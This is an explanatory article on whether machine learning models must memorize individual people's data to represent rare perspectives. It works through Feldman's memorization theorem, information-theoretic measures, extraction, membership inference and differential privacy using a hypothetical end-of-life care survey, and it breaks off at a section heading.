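# Does representing rare human perspectives in trained models require memorizing individuals?

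## What do "representing a perspective" and "memorizing a person" mean?

Machine learning models learn from examples, many of which come from people, such as survey answers, ratings of chatbot replies, essays and messages. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's outputs fit the examples. The model can learn an opinion that thousands of people express without depending on any one of them, but if only a few people express it, everything the model learns about it from those data comes from their records.

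Developers who work on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to reflect a range of human values instead of one average, including views that few people hold. Privacy researchers want trained models not to retain or reveal things about particular people. These aims can conflict. Theorists have proved that in some settings a model cannot come close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing individual rare examples. How far that proof applies to human opinions depends on what "represent" and "memorize" mean, and researchers use "memorize" in several senses.

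Here, a perspective is a pattern of values, judgments or experience that shows in how a person answers, rates or writes. A holder is a person who has a given perspective and whose data may be in the training set.

Suppose 50,000 people each answer forty multiple-choice questions on end-of-life care, such as whether doctors may switch off a ventilator, and can add a comment in their own words. They give their age, region and religious denomination, but not their name. A developer trains a language model on the results. One small denomination teaches that people may decline to start a treatment but may not stop one that has begun. Most other respondents treat stopping and not starting alike. In the first version of the example, a single respondent, Ruth, holds the religious view. In the second, ten people hold it, and in the third, 1,000 do, which is 2% of the sample.

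The number of people in the data who hold a perspective need not match the number in the world. Ruth's record would look the same whether she were the last member of her denomination or the only one of 20,000 members who filled in the form.

### Three meanings of representation

Prediction is the easiest meaning to test. A tester gives the model a new holder's denomination, or her first five answers, and checks whether it predicts her other answers correctly. To pass, the model has to generalize from the holders in its training data to a person outside it.

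A model could also represent the view by stating it accurately when a user asks what the denomination teaches about ventilators. If the training data include a pamphlet by the denomination's clergy, the model can learn this without data from any survey respondent. But a model that states the official teaching correctly may still predict members' views badly, since members of a religion often depart from its doctrine.

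The remaining meaning of representing a perspective is giving it due weight in general behaviour. If a hospital administrator asks the model to draft a standard consent form and doesn't mention religion, the test is whether the draft lets a patient decline new treatments while refusing to have a current one stopped. A model can predict perfectly how people with this view would answer questions and still write a form that doesn't accommodate them. How much weight the view is due is a moral question that can't be settled by counting the people who hold it. Weighting views by their number of holders would give Ruth's view one part in 50,000, so in practice the form would leave it out. Someone who thinks a consent form should accommodate every sincere objection would reject that rule.

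The theorems on memorization are about prediction. Even if someone proved that accurate prediction requires memorizing Ruth's answers, a model might still be able to describe her view, or allow for it, without memorizing them.

### Fitting a label

In *SoK*, a survey of memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) call the contrast between memorization and learning somewhat artificial, since nearest-neighbour methods, for instance, only store examples and look up the closest one. They also separate memorization from overfitting, the stage at which further training makes a model worse on new data, because memorization usually begins earlier. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found definitions that contradict one another, and many papers that use "memorization" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting".

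The definition behind the best-known theorem comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a training set S, a training algorithm A and an example i with input x and label y, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined label memorization as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model h labels the example correctly when the training set includes it. The second is the same probability after retraining without the example. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so both terms are averages over many possible runs.

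Suppose each training example is one respondent's answer to the ventilator question. If models trained with Ruth's answer reproduce it 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, her score is the difference, 0.85. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5, so Ruth's label counts as memorized. If 1,000 respondents hold her view, the model can learn the same answer from the other 999, and removing Ruth's might lower the probability only from 95% to 94.9%. The model gives the same answer about her in both cases, but that answer depends on her data only in the first.

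The score can mislead when very few people hold a perspective. If Ruth's sister gave identical answers, removing only Ruth's would barely change the prediction. Both women would score near zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on their answers.

Label memorization also covers only the effect of Ruth's example on the model's output for that same example, which Usynin and colleagues call self-influence. Representation in the predictive sense requires cross-influence, the effect of her example on the prediction for somebody else. If Ruth ticked the wrong box, a model could memorize her mistake without getting better at predicting anyone else who holds her perspective.

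Three further terms come from Feldman's model of data. A subpopulation is a set of examples similar enough that learning one helps to predict the others. It need not match a demographic group, because it depends on which similarities the learning algorithm picks up. The ten holders might form one subpopulation, or two if half of them are nurses who answer in clinical language. The long tail consists of the many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. Singletons can be common even in big datasets. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible subpopulations, where the second most frequent subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons.

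Except in cases where the harm is recognizable but hard to define, label memorization harms Ruth only if someone can ask the model about her and the answer is something she would rather keep private.

 Her denomination and her answer on ventilators may be no secret in her parish, while her employer has no business learning either.

### Holding information beyond the view

A second group of definitions counts bits. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, define excess memorization as

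$$I(\text{model};\text{data})-I(\text{model};\theta)$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and θ is the distribution that the data came from. Everything that the model holds about its training examples goes in, and whatever is really knowledge of the wider population comes out again. What remains concerns these particular examples. The definition builds on Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, who described problems in which accurate models must hold even irrelevant details.

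Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply a similar idea to single records. They estimate how much further a trained model can compress a text than a reference model that approximates the general distribution, and call the extra compression unintended memorization. In their example, a training text gives the value of 2^100, which a model that can do arithmetic may produce without having stored it.

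Label memorization can be high when excess information is low, and vice versa. Suppose Ruth is the only respondent who ticked her denomination's box, and the model retains only the link between that box and "do not stop the ventilator". Her label memorization is high, but if the link holds for the denomination at large, it is knowledge about the population, and the excess is close to zero. On the question about pain relief, Ruth agrees with nearly everyone, so her label memorization is about zero. Yet the model may still have stored the ward number and the misspelled drug name from her comment, which could identify her but don't help represent her view.

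Whether Ruth's view belongs to the population or only to her depends on whether other people share it, which her record cannot show. The formula assumes a known dividing line between the view and the person. That line can be drawn from the data when there are 1,000 holders, but it has to be assumed when there is only one.

### Learning one person's pattern of judgment

A model might learn how Ruth in particular judges. It would then predict her answers to questions she never saw, more accurately than her denomination, age and region alone would allow. For example, she might make an exception for feeding tubes because of how her father died. Of the five senses, this is the closest to the ordinary idea of memorizing a person, and it has the least literature. The nearest work concerns movement rather than judgment. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) examines individual-level memorization in models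 that predict where people will go next. In one dataset, from Shanghai, workplaces tended to be easier to guess for users whose habits the model had memorized more strongly. The trend may be weaker in the other datasets.

This can happen without much label memorization. Ruth gave forty answers, and the model may be able to predict any one of them from the other thirty-nine, so each answer's memorization score stays low even though the model has learned a good deal about her.

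In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show the difference between learning a rule and storing its results. They trained language models on invented job applications, each with a portal number computed from other details in the file by an unstated rule. The models learned a simple rule within a few passes through the data, then derived the numbers and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, they could improve only by memorizing which number went with each applicant's name and identifier. A shared view resembles the simple rule if enough of the people who hold it reveal it. The analogy is loose because a religious outlook is not a formula and the people who hold it make exceptions.

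Whether their method counts a view as memorized depends on how many people hold it. They split the data at random into halves, train one model on each, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. Whatever both halves support cancels out. With 1,000 holders, about 500 land in each half, so the view cancels out and only personal quirks count as memorization. With ten, each half will almost certainly get some, though perhaps too few for both models to learn the view equally well. If Ruth is the only holder, she can be in only one half, so both her view and her quirks count as memorization.

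### Reproducing text and revealing participation

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of memorization. Memorization is discoverable if the model completes a training text exactly when given its beginning, and extractable if any prompt can produce the text. If Ruth used the comment box to write about her father's last week in a named hospital, a model that repeats the passage exposes them both, whether or not it predicts her views correctly.

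A model can repeat training text without exposing a person. If 600 of the 1,000 holders quote the same line of scripture, the model may reproduce the line perfectly and reveal nothing about any of them. One definition that Wei and colleagues review counts the training examples that contain an extractable string, because a string found in very few is more worrying than one found in hundreds. Morris and colleagues add that users can get a language model to produce almost any string, so the output alone does not prove that the model memorized it.

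Counterfactual memorization applies the with-minus-without difference of label memorization to any measure of performance. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved that counterfactual memorization and extraction can each occur without the other when auditors rely on the usual scores, which use only the probabilities a model gives to the text in question. A low memorization score for Ruth's comment therefore does not guarantee that nobody can extract it.

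Finally, membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker normally has the record already and learns only that it was used in training. That may be harmless for a general survey of 50,000 people, but if the developer had recruited only hospice patients, it would reveal that Ruth was dying. The attacker can learn this even if the model never repeats a word she wrote, as long as the model is slightly more confident on her record than on similar records it wasn't trained on.

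### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone's data can change the result of training. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalized in 2025, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one individual's data, and every set of outcomes S,

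$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]$$

Let D₁ be the survey with Ruth and D₂ the survey without her. The inequality must hold in both directions, so her data can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose training without Ruth's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that predicts her denomination's answer on ventilators. With her data, the chance can be at most 1.1% if epsilon is 0.1, and at most 2.7% if epsilon is 1. If epsilon is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee barely limits the chance of this outcome. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 protect well in most cases, while many deployments use values between 1 and 20. Many methods for training neural networks meet a slightly weaker version of the inequality, which adds a small constant,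 delta, to the right-hand side.

The outcome in that calculation is that the model represents Ruth's view. Differential privacy limits both leaking her comment and learning from her what her denomination believes, without distinguishing between them. The limit loosens quickly for groups. For ten people who hold the view, the factor is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at an epsilon of 1, so the definition can permit a model to learn the view from all ten even when it rules out learning it from one. This does not establish whether practical training methods can do so.

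Che and colleagues derived the exact upper bound on counterfactual memorization, which is tanh(ε/2) for a score between 0 and 1. The bound is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.96 at ε = 4. The same bound applies to label memorization, so at ε = 1 no protected example can reach Feldman's suggested threshold of 0.5.

This guarantee depends on the privacy unit it protects, which can be one example, one stretch of text, or everything from one person. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) points out that protecting single items can still expose patterns across a person's documents or conversations. If the developer protects each of Ruth's forty answers with an epsilon of 0.1, the factor for all forty together is e⁴, or about 55. A guarantee that looks strict for any one answer is therefore weak for her pattern of judgment. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), most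 papers on differentially private synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. Protecting each user is perhaps the most meaningful choice, but it still leaves gaps. If Ruth's daughter describes her mother's wishes in her own comment, protecting everything Ruth wrote does not cover that comment.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from facts about a group. If a model learns a view from 1,000 people who hold it, anyone who knows Ruth's denomination can use the model to guess her answers, even if she never saw the survey. That guess could hurt her, or help a doctor treat her as she would wish. The model hasn't memorized her in any of the five senses, and banning such guesses would amount to banning models from representing the view.

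### The question in precise form

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) concludes from recent theory that whether a model can avoid memorization depends heavily on the notion of memorization and on the form in which one stores what the model learned. A single yes or no is therefore unlikely. The question whether representing rare perspectives requires memorizing individuals divides into these:

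- If the training data contain one holder, can a model predict other holders' answers about as well as possible while that holder's label memorization stays low?
- How many bits of excess information about the holders must an accurate model contain, and how fast does the number fall as one holder becomes ten or 1,000?
- Are holders of rare views more exposed than other people to extraction and membership inference in real models?
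- With each person as the privacy unit, how much accuracy on holders' answers does a given epsilon cost?
- When a model predicts a small group well, has it learned what the members share, or how a few particular members judge?
- Can a model state a rare view accurately, or give it due weight, with no data from its holders?

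## Why might a single rare example have to be memorized?

Feldman proved in 2019 that, for some kinds of data, an algorithm that ignores lone examples that fit no pattern cannot get close to the lowest achievable error on new data, even though most of those examples may be worthless. This conflicts with how machine learning is usually taught. Courses generally present memorization as the opposite of generalization, as Feldman and Zhang note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and on that view a good algorithm ignores such examples.

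### Feldman's model

Feldman starts with a world of N subpopulations. In the simplest version, the algorithm can't distinguish between members of a subpopulation, and they all have the same correct label. In the survey on end-of-life care, a subpopulation would be everyone with a particular outlook, and the label would be their shared answer to the ventilator question. The algorithm receives n random examples with their labels. It must then label a new random example from the same world, and its error is the probability that it labels that example incorrectly.

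The algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation. Feldman models this uncertainty with a frequency prior, a list of possible frequencies. Each subpopulation independently gets a random entry from the list, and the entries are then rescaled to add up to 1. The list can contain a few large values and thousands of tiny ones, but it doesn't specify which subpopulation gets which value.

The labels come from a separate random draw. The theorem applies most strongly when the labels of other subpopulations don't help predict this one's label. That can happen because there is no pattern to find, or because finding it would take too much computation.

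Feldman averages the error over all these random draws and compares it with the lowest average error that any algorithm could achieve. That minimum may be well above zero, since no algorithm can reliably label subpopulations missing from its data.

### What it costs to ignore a singleton

For singletons, Feldman's main result (Theorem 2.3) comes to

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{optimum}+\tau_1\times\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the model gets wrong}]$$

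A model gets a singleton wrong if, after training, it gives that example a different label from the one in the data. Each such failure adds τ₁ to the expected error, where

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and 𝔼 is the average over the frequencies it might have.

A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. The fraction in the formula is an average of α weighted by this probability (the factor n cancels). So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it has appeared exactly once in the data.

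The rest of the proof is mostly routine. A new example belongs to the singleton's subpopulation with probability τ₁ on average, and a model with the wrong label for that subpopulation will get the new example wrong too. Since frequencies and labels are independent, a singleton's label doesn't indicate whether its subpopulation is one of the larger ones, so mislabeling any singleton adds the same expected error. The best algorithm repeats the label it saw for each subpopulation in the data and makes its best guess about the rest, which doesn't require the prior. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice or more.

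### Why the algorithm can't skip the outliers

Suppose the 50,000 respondents are a random sample from a country of 50 million people. Half the population is divided among 25,000 outlooks with 1,000 holders each, and the other half among 2.5 million outlooks with ten holders each. Each larger outlook is held by one person in 50,000, a frequency of 1/n, and each smaller one has a frequency of 1/(100n).

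| | Larger outlooks | Smaller outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of each | 1,000 | 10 |
| Number of outlooks | 25,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1/n | 1/(100n) |
| Chance of appearing exactly once | 37% | 1% |
| Expected number of singletons | 9,200 | 24,750 |
| Share of all singletons | 27% | 73% |

Nearly three-quarters of the singletons are outliers whose labels apply to almost nobody else. But the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is still

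$$\tau_1\approx 0.27\times\frac{1}{n}+0.73\times\frac{1}{100n}\approx\frac{0.28}{n}$$

or about 278 people. If Ruth is a singleton, she most likely shares her outlook with nine others, but there is a 27% chance that she shares it with 999. For every singleton the model gets wrong, it should therefore expect to be wrong about 278 people.

If the question has two possible answers and nothing else in the data helps to predict them, the lowest possible error is about 34%. An algorithm achieves this by memorizing every label it sees and guessing at random for outlooks it hasn't seen. If it also guesses at random for outlooks it has seen only once, its error rises to about 43%.

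If the data marked which singletons were outliers, the algorithm could ignore all 24,750 of them and lose only a quarter of a percentage point. Without that information, it can't separate them from the useful singletons, because a respondent whose view is shared by nine other people and one whose view is shared by 999 both appear in the data as one person with unfamiliar answers. The algorithm therefore has to memorize about 34,000 labels to get the 9,200 useful ones.

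In a starker case from Feldman, the outliers have frequency 1/n². An algorithm that knows the true frequencies can leave out the outliers and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. An algorithm that knows only the prior and fits half the dataset falls more than 13 percentage points short of the optimum. Memorizing outliers is necessary here only because the algorithm doesn't know which examples they are.

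### A more realistic long tail

These two-frequency worlds are artificial. Feldman's main numerical example is the long tail from the previous section, with 50,000 examples, 50,000 subpopulations and about 17% singletons. Its frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so a typical singleton is worth about five times as much as the worst case would suggest. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that does no better than chance on the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. With two labels, its error is about 4 points above the optimum of 8.5%.

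That 15% comes from subpopulations with no examples in the data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to facts in training text. The probability that the next item will be of an unseen kind is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. So if 17% of respondents are singletons, about 17% of the public have outlooks that no respondent has, and with ten possible labels, a guess about them is wrong nine times in ten. Memorizing respondents does not help a model represent these people. In the Zipf example, they outnumber the people who share an outlook with a singleton by about two to one, which suggests that a developer who wants to represent rare views should worry at least as much about who is missing from the data as about memorization.

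There must also be enough subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n for ignoring singletons to noticeably reduce accuracy. If every subpopulation were either well represented or extremely rare, the data could still contain many singletons, but nearly all of them would be outliers. Feldman shows that ignoring them would then barely reduce accuracy.

Human outlooks may be distributed with a long tail, and there is some evidence that religions are. *Statistical Dynamics of Religions and Adherents* ranks religions by number of adherents and finds that a Zipf-type line fits two datasets except at the extremes, which include the smallest religions. Religions are also much coarser than perspectives in the sense used here, since members of one religion can disagree about ventilators. The relevant part of the tail also depends on the size of the dataset. In a survey of 50,000 people, the groups that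 matter most for the theorem are those with about one member in 50,000 people. In a survey of 5 million, they would be those with about one member in 5 million people, and a group with one respondent in the smaller survey would have about 100.

### From fitting a label to memorizing it

The argument so far shows only that a near-optimal model must fit most singletons, meaning that it must give them the labels they had in the data. How much label memorization that takes depends on how often models trained on the rest of the data would get the example wrong. If models trained without Ruth's answer get it wrong 90% of the time, a model that fits it perfectly has a memorization score of 0.9. If they get it wrong only 5% of the time, the score is 0.05.

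Anything that limits memorization will therefore stop a model from fitting singletons that are hard to predict. Feldman uses this to derive a loss in accuracy from compression, regularization (methods that penalize complicated models) and differential privacy, and shows that this loss can be larger for some groups than for others.

### When no two examples are the same

In real data, the members of a subpopulation aren't identical. Two people from Ruth's denomination will differ in age, region or the wording of their comments, and an image or a long text almost never recurs exactly. The simple version of the argument then fails, because an engineer could change any trained model's outputs on the exact training inputs and nowhere else. The model would then fit none of its training data, but its error on new data would be practically the same.

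Feldman's fix is a condition called subpopulation coupling. An algorithm is coupled with strength λ if the distribution of labels its trained models give a singleton is within 1−λ of the distribution they give a random other member of the same subpopulation, measured by total variation distance (the largest gap in the probability of any set of labels). The penalty for getting the singleton wrong then becomes λτ₁. At λ = 1, the model predicts the same thing for Ruth as for the people who share her outlook, so the full penalty of τ₁ applies. At λ = 0, the model could be wrong about Ruth and right about everyone like her, so the theorem gives no reason to fit her answer.

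Coupling makes memorizing one person useful for representing others. A nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives each new case the label of the closest stored example, has full coupling if members of a subpopulation are always closer to one another than to outsiders. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers if the data have very many dimensions and different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In his simple example, a sufficient number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of training examples. He has no such proof for deep neural networks, but he argues that they probably behave similarly because their last layer has some of the properties of both kinds of algorithm.

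With survey data, it matters which people the model treats as similar. If it groups respondents by vocabulary, and Ruth happens to write like a nurse, it may apply her answer to nurses who disagree with her and not to members of her own denomination. The theorem then applies to the groups the algorithm has formed, so memorizing a group's single example represents a perspective only if the groups correspond to perspectives.

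Memorization may also have benefits outside the theorem, which counts only improvements within the singleton's own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features. A model that had learned Ruth's view from her, and a rare view about pain relief from somebody else, might do better on a person who holds both.

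### When the label may be wrong

Ruth may have ticked the wrong box. If 1,000 people share her view, the algorithm can infer the right answer from the others, and memorizing her mistake would be pointless or harmful. If she is alone, her answer is the best evidence available, so fitting it is still optimal. The harm from not fitting it is proportional to how much more likely her recorded answer is to be correct than the next most likely answer.

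Suppose that a fifth of respondents answer a yes/no question at random. With no other evidence, a recorded answer is correct with probability 0.9, which gives a margin of 0.8. In the example with two kinds of outlook, the extra error from ignoring a singleton falls from 0.28/n to 0.22/n. That is still enough to justify memorizing the singletons, including the mistakes, because the algorithm can't recognize either the mistakes or the outliers.

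### Do human perspectives meet the conditions?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. Extending them to opinions raises additional problems.

The theorem is about models that are nearly as accurate as possible, and a developer may not need one. In the Zipf example with ten labels, the error is about 15% if the model memorizes singletons and about 22% if it doesn't, so a developer who can accept 22% doesn't need the model to memorize any of them. The theorem also doesn't require memorizing any particular person. Leaving out Ruth alone would raise the error by 0.47/50,000, or about one extra wrong prediction in 106,000. A developer could honour her request to be left out with almost no loss of accuracy, but could not do the same for every singleton.

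If Ruth was the only source for her view, however, the extra errors behind that tiny average all fall on people who share it. Someone who thinks each perspective should count equally, no matter how few people hold it, would not measure success by average error. They would not need Feldman's argument that an apparent outlier might turn out to be common. To them, a view with ten holders would be worth learning even if everyone knew it had only ten, and the case for memorizing its one respondent would be stronger than the theorem implies.

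It also matters whether Ruth's answer can be predicted from the rest of the data. Birthdays are the clearest case of Feldman's condition, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a language model that has had only its initial training on text will make up at least 20% of birthdays. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no such statistical reason for models to make up systematic facts such as sums. Opinions fall somewhere in between. If the training data also include the clergy's pamphlet on ventilators, or if Ruth's denomination closely resembles a larger one, a good model might predict her answer without training on it. Her label would then need little memorization, even though she was the only person in the survey who held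 that view.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models that predict individual annotators (people whose ratings serve as training data) do better on annotators who tend to agree with others. This would be expected if unusual views were hard to infer from other people's data, although some of the annotators who disagree may just be careless. More surprisingly, the models did not do significantly better on people who had contributed more annotations. Feldman's theorem implies that an optimal algorithm would benefit from a rare person's own data, but not that existing algorithms do.

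A more serious difficulty is that one person's view may not represent the group's. Feldman assumes that everyone in a subpopulation has the same correct label. Suppose instead that 60% of Ruth's denomination answer one way and 40% the other. A model that has seen one member's answer and predicts the same for the next is right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, because both members belong to the majority 36% of the time and to the minority 16%. If 90% agreed, it would be right 82% of the time. Feldman acknowledges that overlapping subpopulations are harder to analyse, though he thinks the basic insight still holds. For opinions, how well it holds depends on how much the holders agree on the question. It is a good reason to memorize Ruth's answer on a point of strict doctrine, but not her personal exception for feeding tubes.

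*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematical setting in which most labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random "facts" that each apply to only one example. From the training data alone, the facts are indistinguishable from noise. A model with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and store the facts as well. But storing a fact only helps it recall that fact, and for some of the simpler methods analysed, the settings that are best for learning the rule make recall worse. If most of what is unusual about singletons in a survey is specific to one person in this way, memorizing them would expose those people without helping the model represent anyone else.

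Survey answers also violate the assumption that examples are independent. Ruth answered forty questions, so a developer who treats each answer as a separate example has forty examples that look alike because one person produced them. Applying the theorem to perspectives requires counting people, because an algorithm that counts examples could treat Ruth as a sizeable group.

Finally, the algorithm in the theorem has no information about the size of any particular subpopulation, but a developer can often look it up. Suppose church records show that Ruth's denomination has 20,000 members in the country of 50 million, or one person in 2,500. Ignoring her view would then lower average accuracy by 20/n, more than 40 times the figure in the Zipf example. (A random sample of 50,000 should have included about 20 members, so the developer should also ask why the survey found only one, and recruit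 more.) If the records show only ten members, Ruth is a known outlier, and leaving out her view barely lowers average accuracy. Better information about group sizes can therefore remove the need to memorize, but only for the smallest groups and by giving a reason to leave them out, which isn't much of a solution for advocates of pluralistic alignment.

### How far does the necessity extend?

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that memorization isn't necessary for good generalization in stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the model's parameters. They show that for any learning algorithm that memorizes its data, there is a substitute with comparable generalization error that does not. They build it by projecting the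 parameters onto a random space with far fewer dimensions and then rounding them.

This doesn't refute Feldman. Sefidgaran and colleagues are answering an earlier claim about convex problems, and they measure memorization by how well someone could use the model to tell its training examples from new ones. They also define generalization error as the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, whereas Feldman means the error on new data. A model that does equally badly on Ruth and on everyone who shares her view has no gap, but it doesn't represent them. Their result does show that the claim "learning requires memorization" is incomplete without the kind of problem and the measure of success.

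The theorem also doesn't establish that real models memorize the examples worth memorizing. In an experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), suppressing memorization stopped an image classifier from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images, which fits the theory. But Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) that models trained on human choices between chatbot replies mostly memorized easy cases, in which the person strongly preferred one reply, even though memorizing controversial cases would have been more useful.

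### Labels and life stories

The theorem requires a model to retain little about Ruth. The model needs the link between her outlook and her answer to the ventilator question, which is a single bit for a yes/no question, and enough information to recognize other people who share her outlook. Her denomination may be enough for that. The theorem gives no reason to store her age, the hospital where her father died, or the wording of her comment. The problems Brown and colleagues described, in which accurate models must also retain irrelevant details, require a different construction and further assumptions.

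A single label can still be sensitive, and labels are harder to separate from life stories in language models, which learn by predicting the next word. When a language model trains on Ruth's comment, each word, including the ward number and the misspelled drug name, is the label for the words before it. Most of these details will never help to predict what anybody else writes. But when an unfamiliar detail appears only once in training, there may be no way to tell whether it will come up again, and the same uncertainty leads Feldman's algorithm to memorize outliers. His theorem does not cover this case, but if the reasoning carries over, there could be a statistical reason for a language model to memorize parts of Ruth's story that have nothing to do with her view. A developer could remove that reason by training on her answers and leaving out her comment.

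## How does the need to memorize change as more people share a view?

Feldman's theorem (2019) shows that a near-optimal model must fit the labels of most singletons, which for Ruth could mean memorizing a single bit. Brown and colleagues found prediction problems that require much more memorization. In these problems, every sufficiently accurate model must contain a large part of many training records, and sometimes nearly all of them, including details irrelevant to the prediction. The need to memorize is greatest when only one person in the data holds a view. It shrinks as more people share the view, at a rate that depends on how the view appears in their records.

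### Why one record is hard to compress

In one of these problems, each record is a long string of yes/no details. Each view fixes a few of the details for everyone who holds it, and coin flips set the rest. The algorithm receives records labelled by view and must work out which view a new record belongs to.

Suppose each record has 10,000 details, Ruth's view fixes 500 of them, and the model only has to distinguish another person who holds her view from a stranger whose details are all set by coin flips. Two people who hold the view match on the 500 fixed details and about half of the other 9,500, or about 5,250 in total. Ruth and a stranger match on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that stores Ruth's whole record and uses 5,125 matches as the cutoff is wrong about 0.6% of the time.

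If the model stores only 1,000 of her details, chosen at random, another holder will match on about 525 of them and a stranger on about 500, give or take 16. These ranges overlap so much that the error rises to about 21%. Storing just ten of the fixed details would be enough, because every holder matches all ten and a stranger does so less than once in 1,000 tries. But nothing in a single record shows which details are fixed, so the model has to store the whole record, 95% of which is irrelevant.

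Brown and colleagues proved that when there are about as many views as records, any near-optimal model, however it is trained, must hold an amount of irrelevant information proportional to the size of the whole dataset. Someone who already knew the fixed details could write an equally good model that was exponentially smaller.

Another of their problems resembles a questionnaire. Each view has its own sequence of yes/no answers. A record contains the start of that sequence, cut off at a random point and with a few slips. The model must predict the next answer of another person who holds the view, whose record can also stop anywhere. Because the model might need any answer in Ruth's record, it comes closer to containing her entire record as its accuracy approaches the best possible. With forty questions, that is only about 20 bits, since the average record stops halfway, and most of it is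 the view itself. But if 5% of answers are slips, about 6 of the 20 bits are information about where Ruth slipped.

These theorems concern how much information a model contains, not whether an attacker with realistic computing power could extract it. Brown and colleagues tested extraction by training simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial records of the first kind, then searching for inputs that a model assigned most confidently to a given view. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits in the singletons. That figure is a poor guide to what an attacker could extract from a language model, because records made of independent coin flips are very different from survey comments.

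### Why weak resemblance is expensive

Feldman and colleagues extended this work to views with any number of holders in the data. They measure excess memorization, written I(model; data | θ), which is the information a model gives about its training records to someone who already knows θ, the true distribution of holders' records.

The main example replaces yes/no details with d measurements. Each holder's measurements combine a faint common pattern with individual variation, both of which follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The model must distinguish new holders from people who don't share the pattern.

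The proof relies on strong data processing inequalities. The ordinary data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information, so a summary of a survey can't contain more about the respondents than the survey did. The strong version puts a number on how much must be lost when two things are only loosely related. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model can contain information about a new holder only by way of the training records.
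2. Those records resemble the new holder only weakly. At most a small share ρ of the information that the model holds about them can therefore be information about the new holder.
3. To recognize new holders with a given accuracy, the model needs a minimum amount of information about them, C.
4. It must therefore hold at least C/ρ bits about the training records.
5. At most a share τ of those bits can be about θ, and the rest is excess.

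$$\text{excess memorization}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\,C$$

Suppose d is 10,000 and two holders resemble each other about as weakly as in the yes/no example. With one record, ρ is 1/400. An error rate of 1% requires a C of about 6.5 bits, so the model needs 2,600 bits about Ruth's record. At most 5% of them can be about the view, so the excess is at least about 2,500 bits. If the developer could accept an error rate of one in three, C would be only a third of a bit, and the minimum excess would fall to about 130 bits.

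With ten records, ρ rises to 1/58 and τ to 34%, and the minimum excess for a 1% error falls to about 250 bits. Ten records together give more information about the next holder than one does, so the model needs less information about those records.

### How fast the requirement falls

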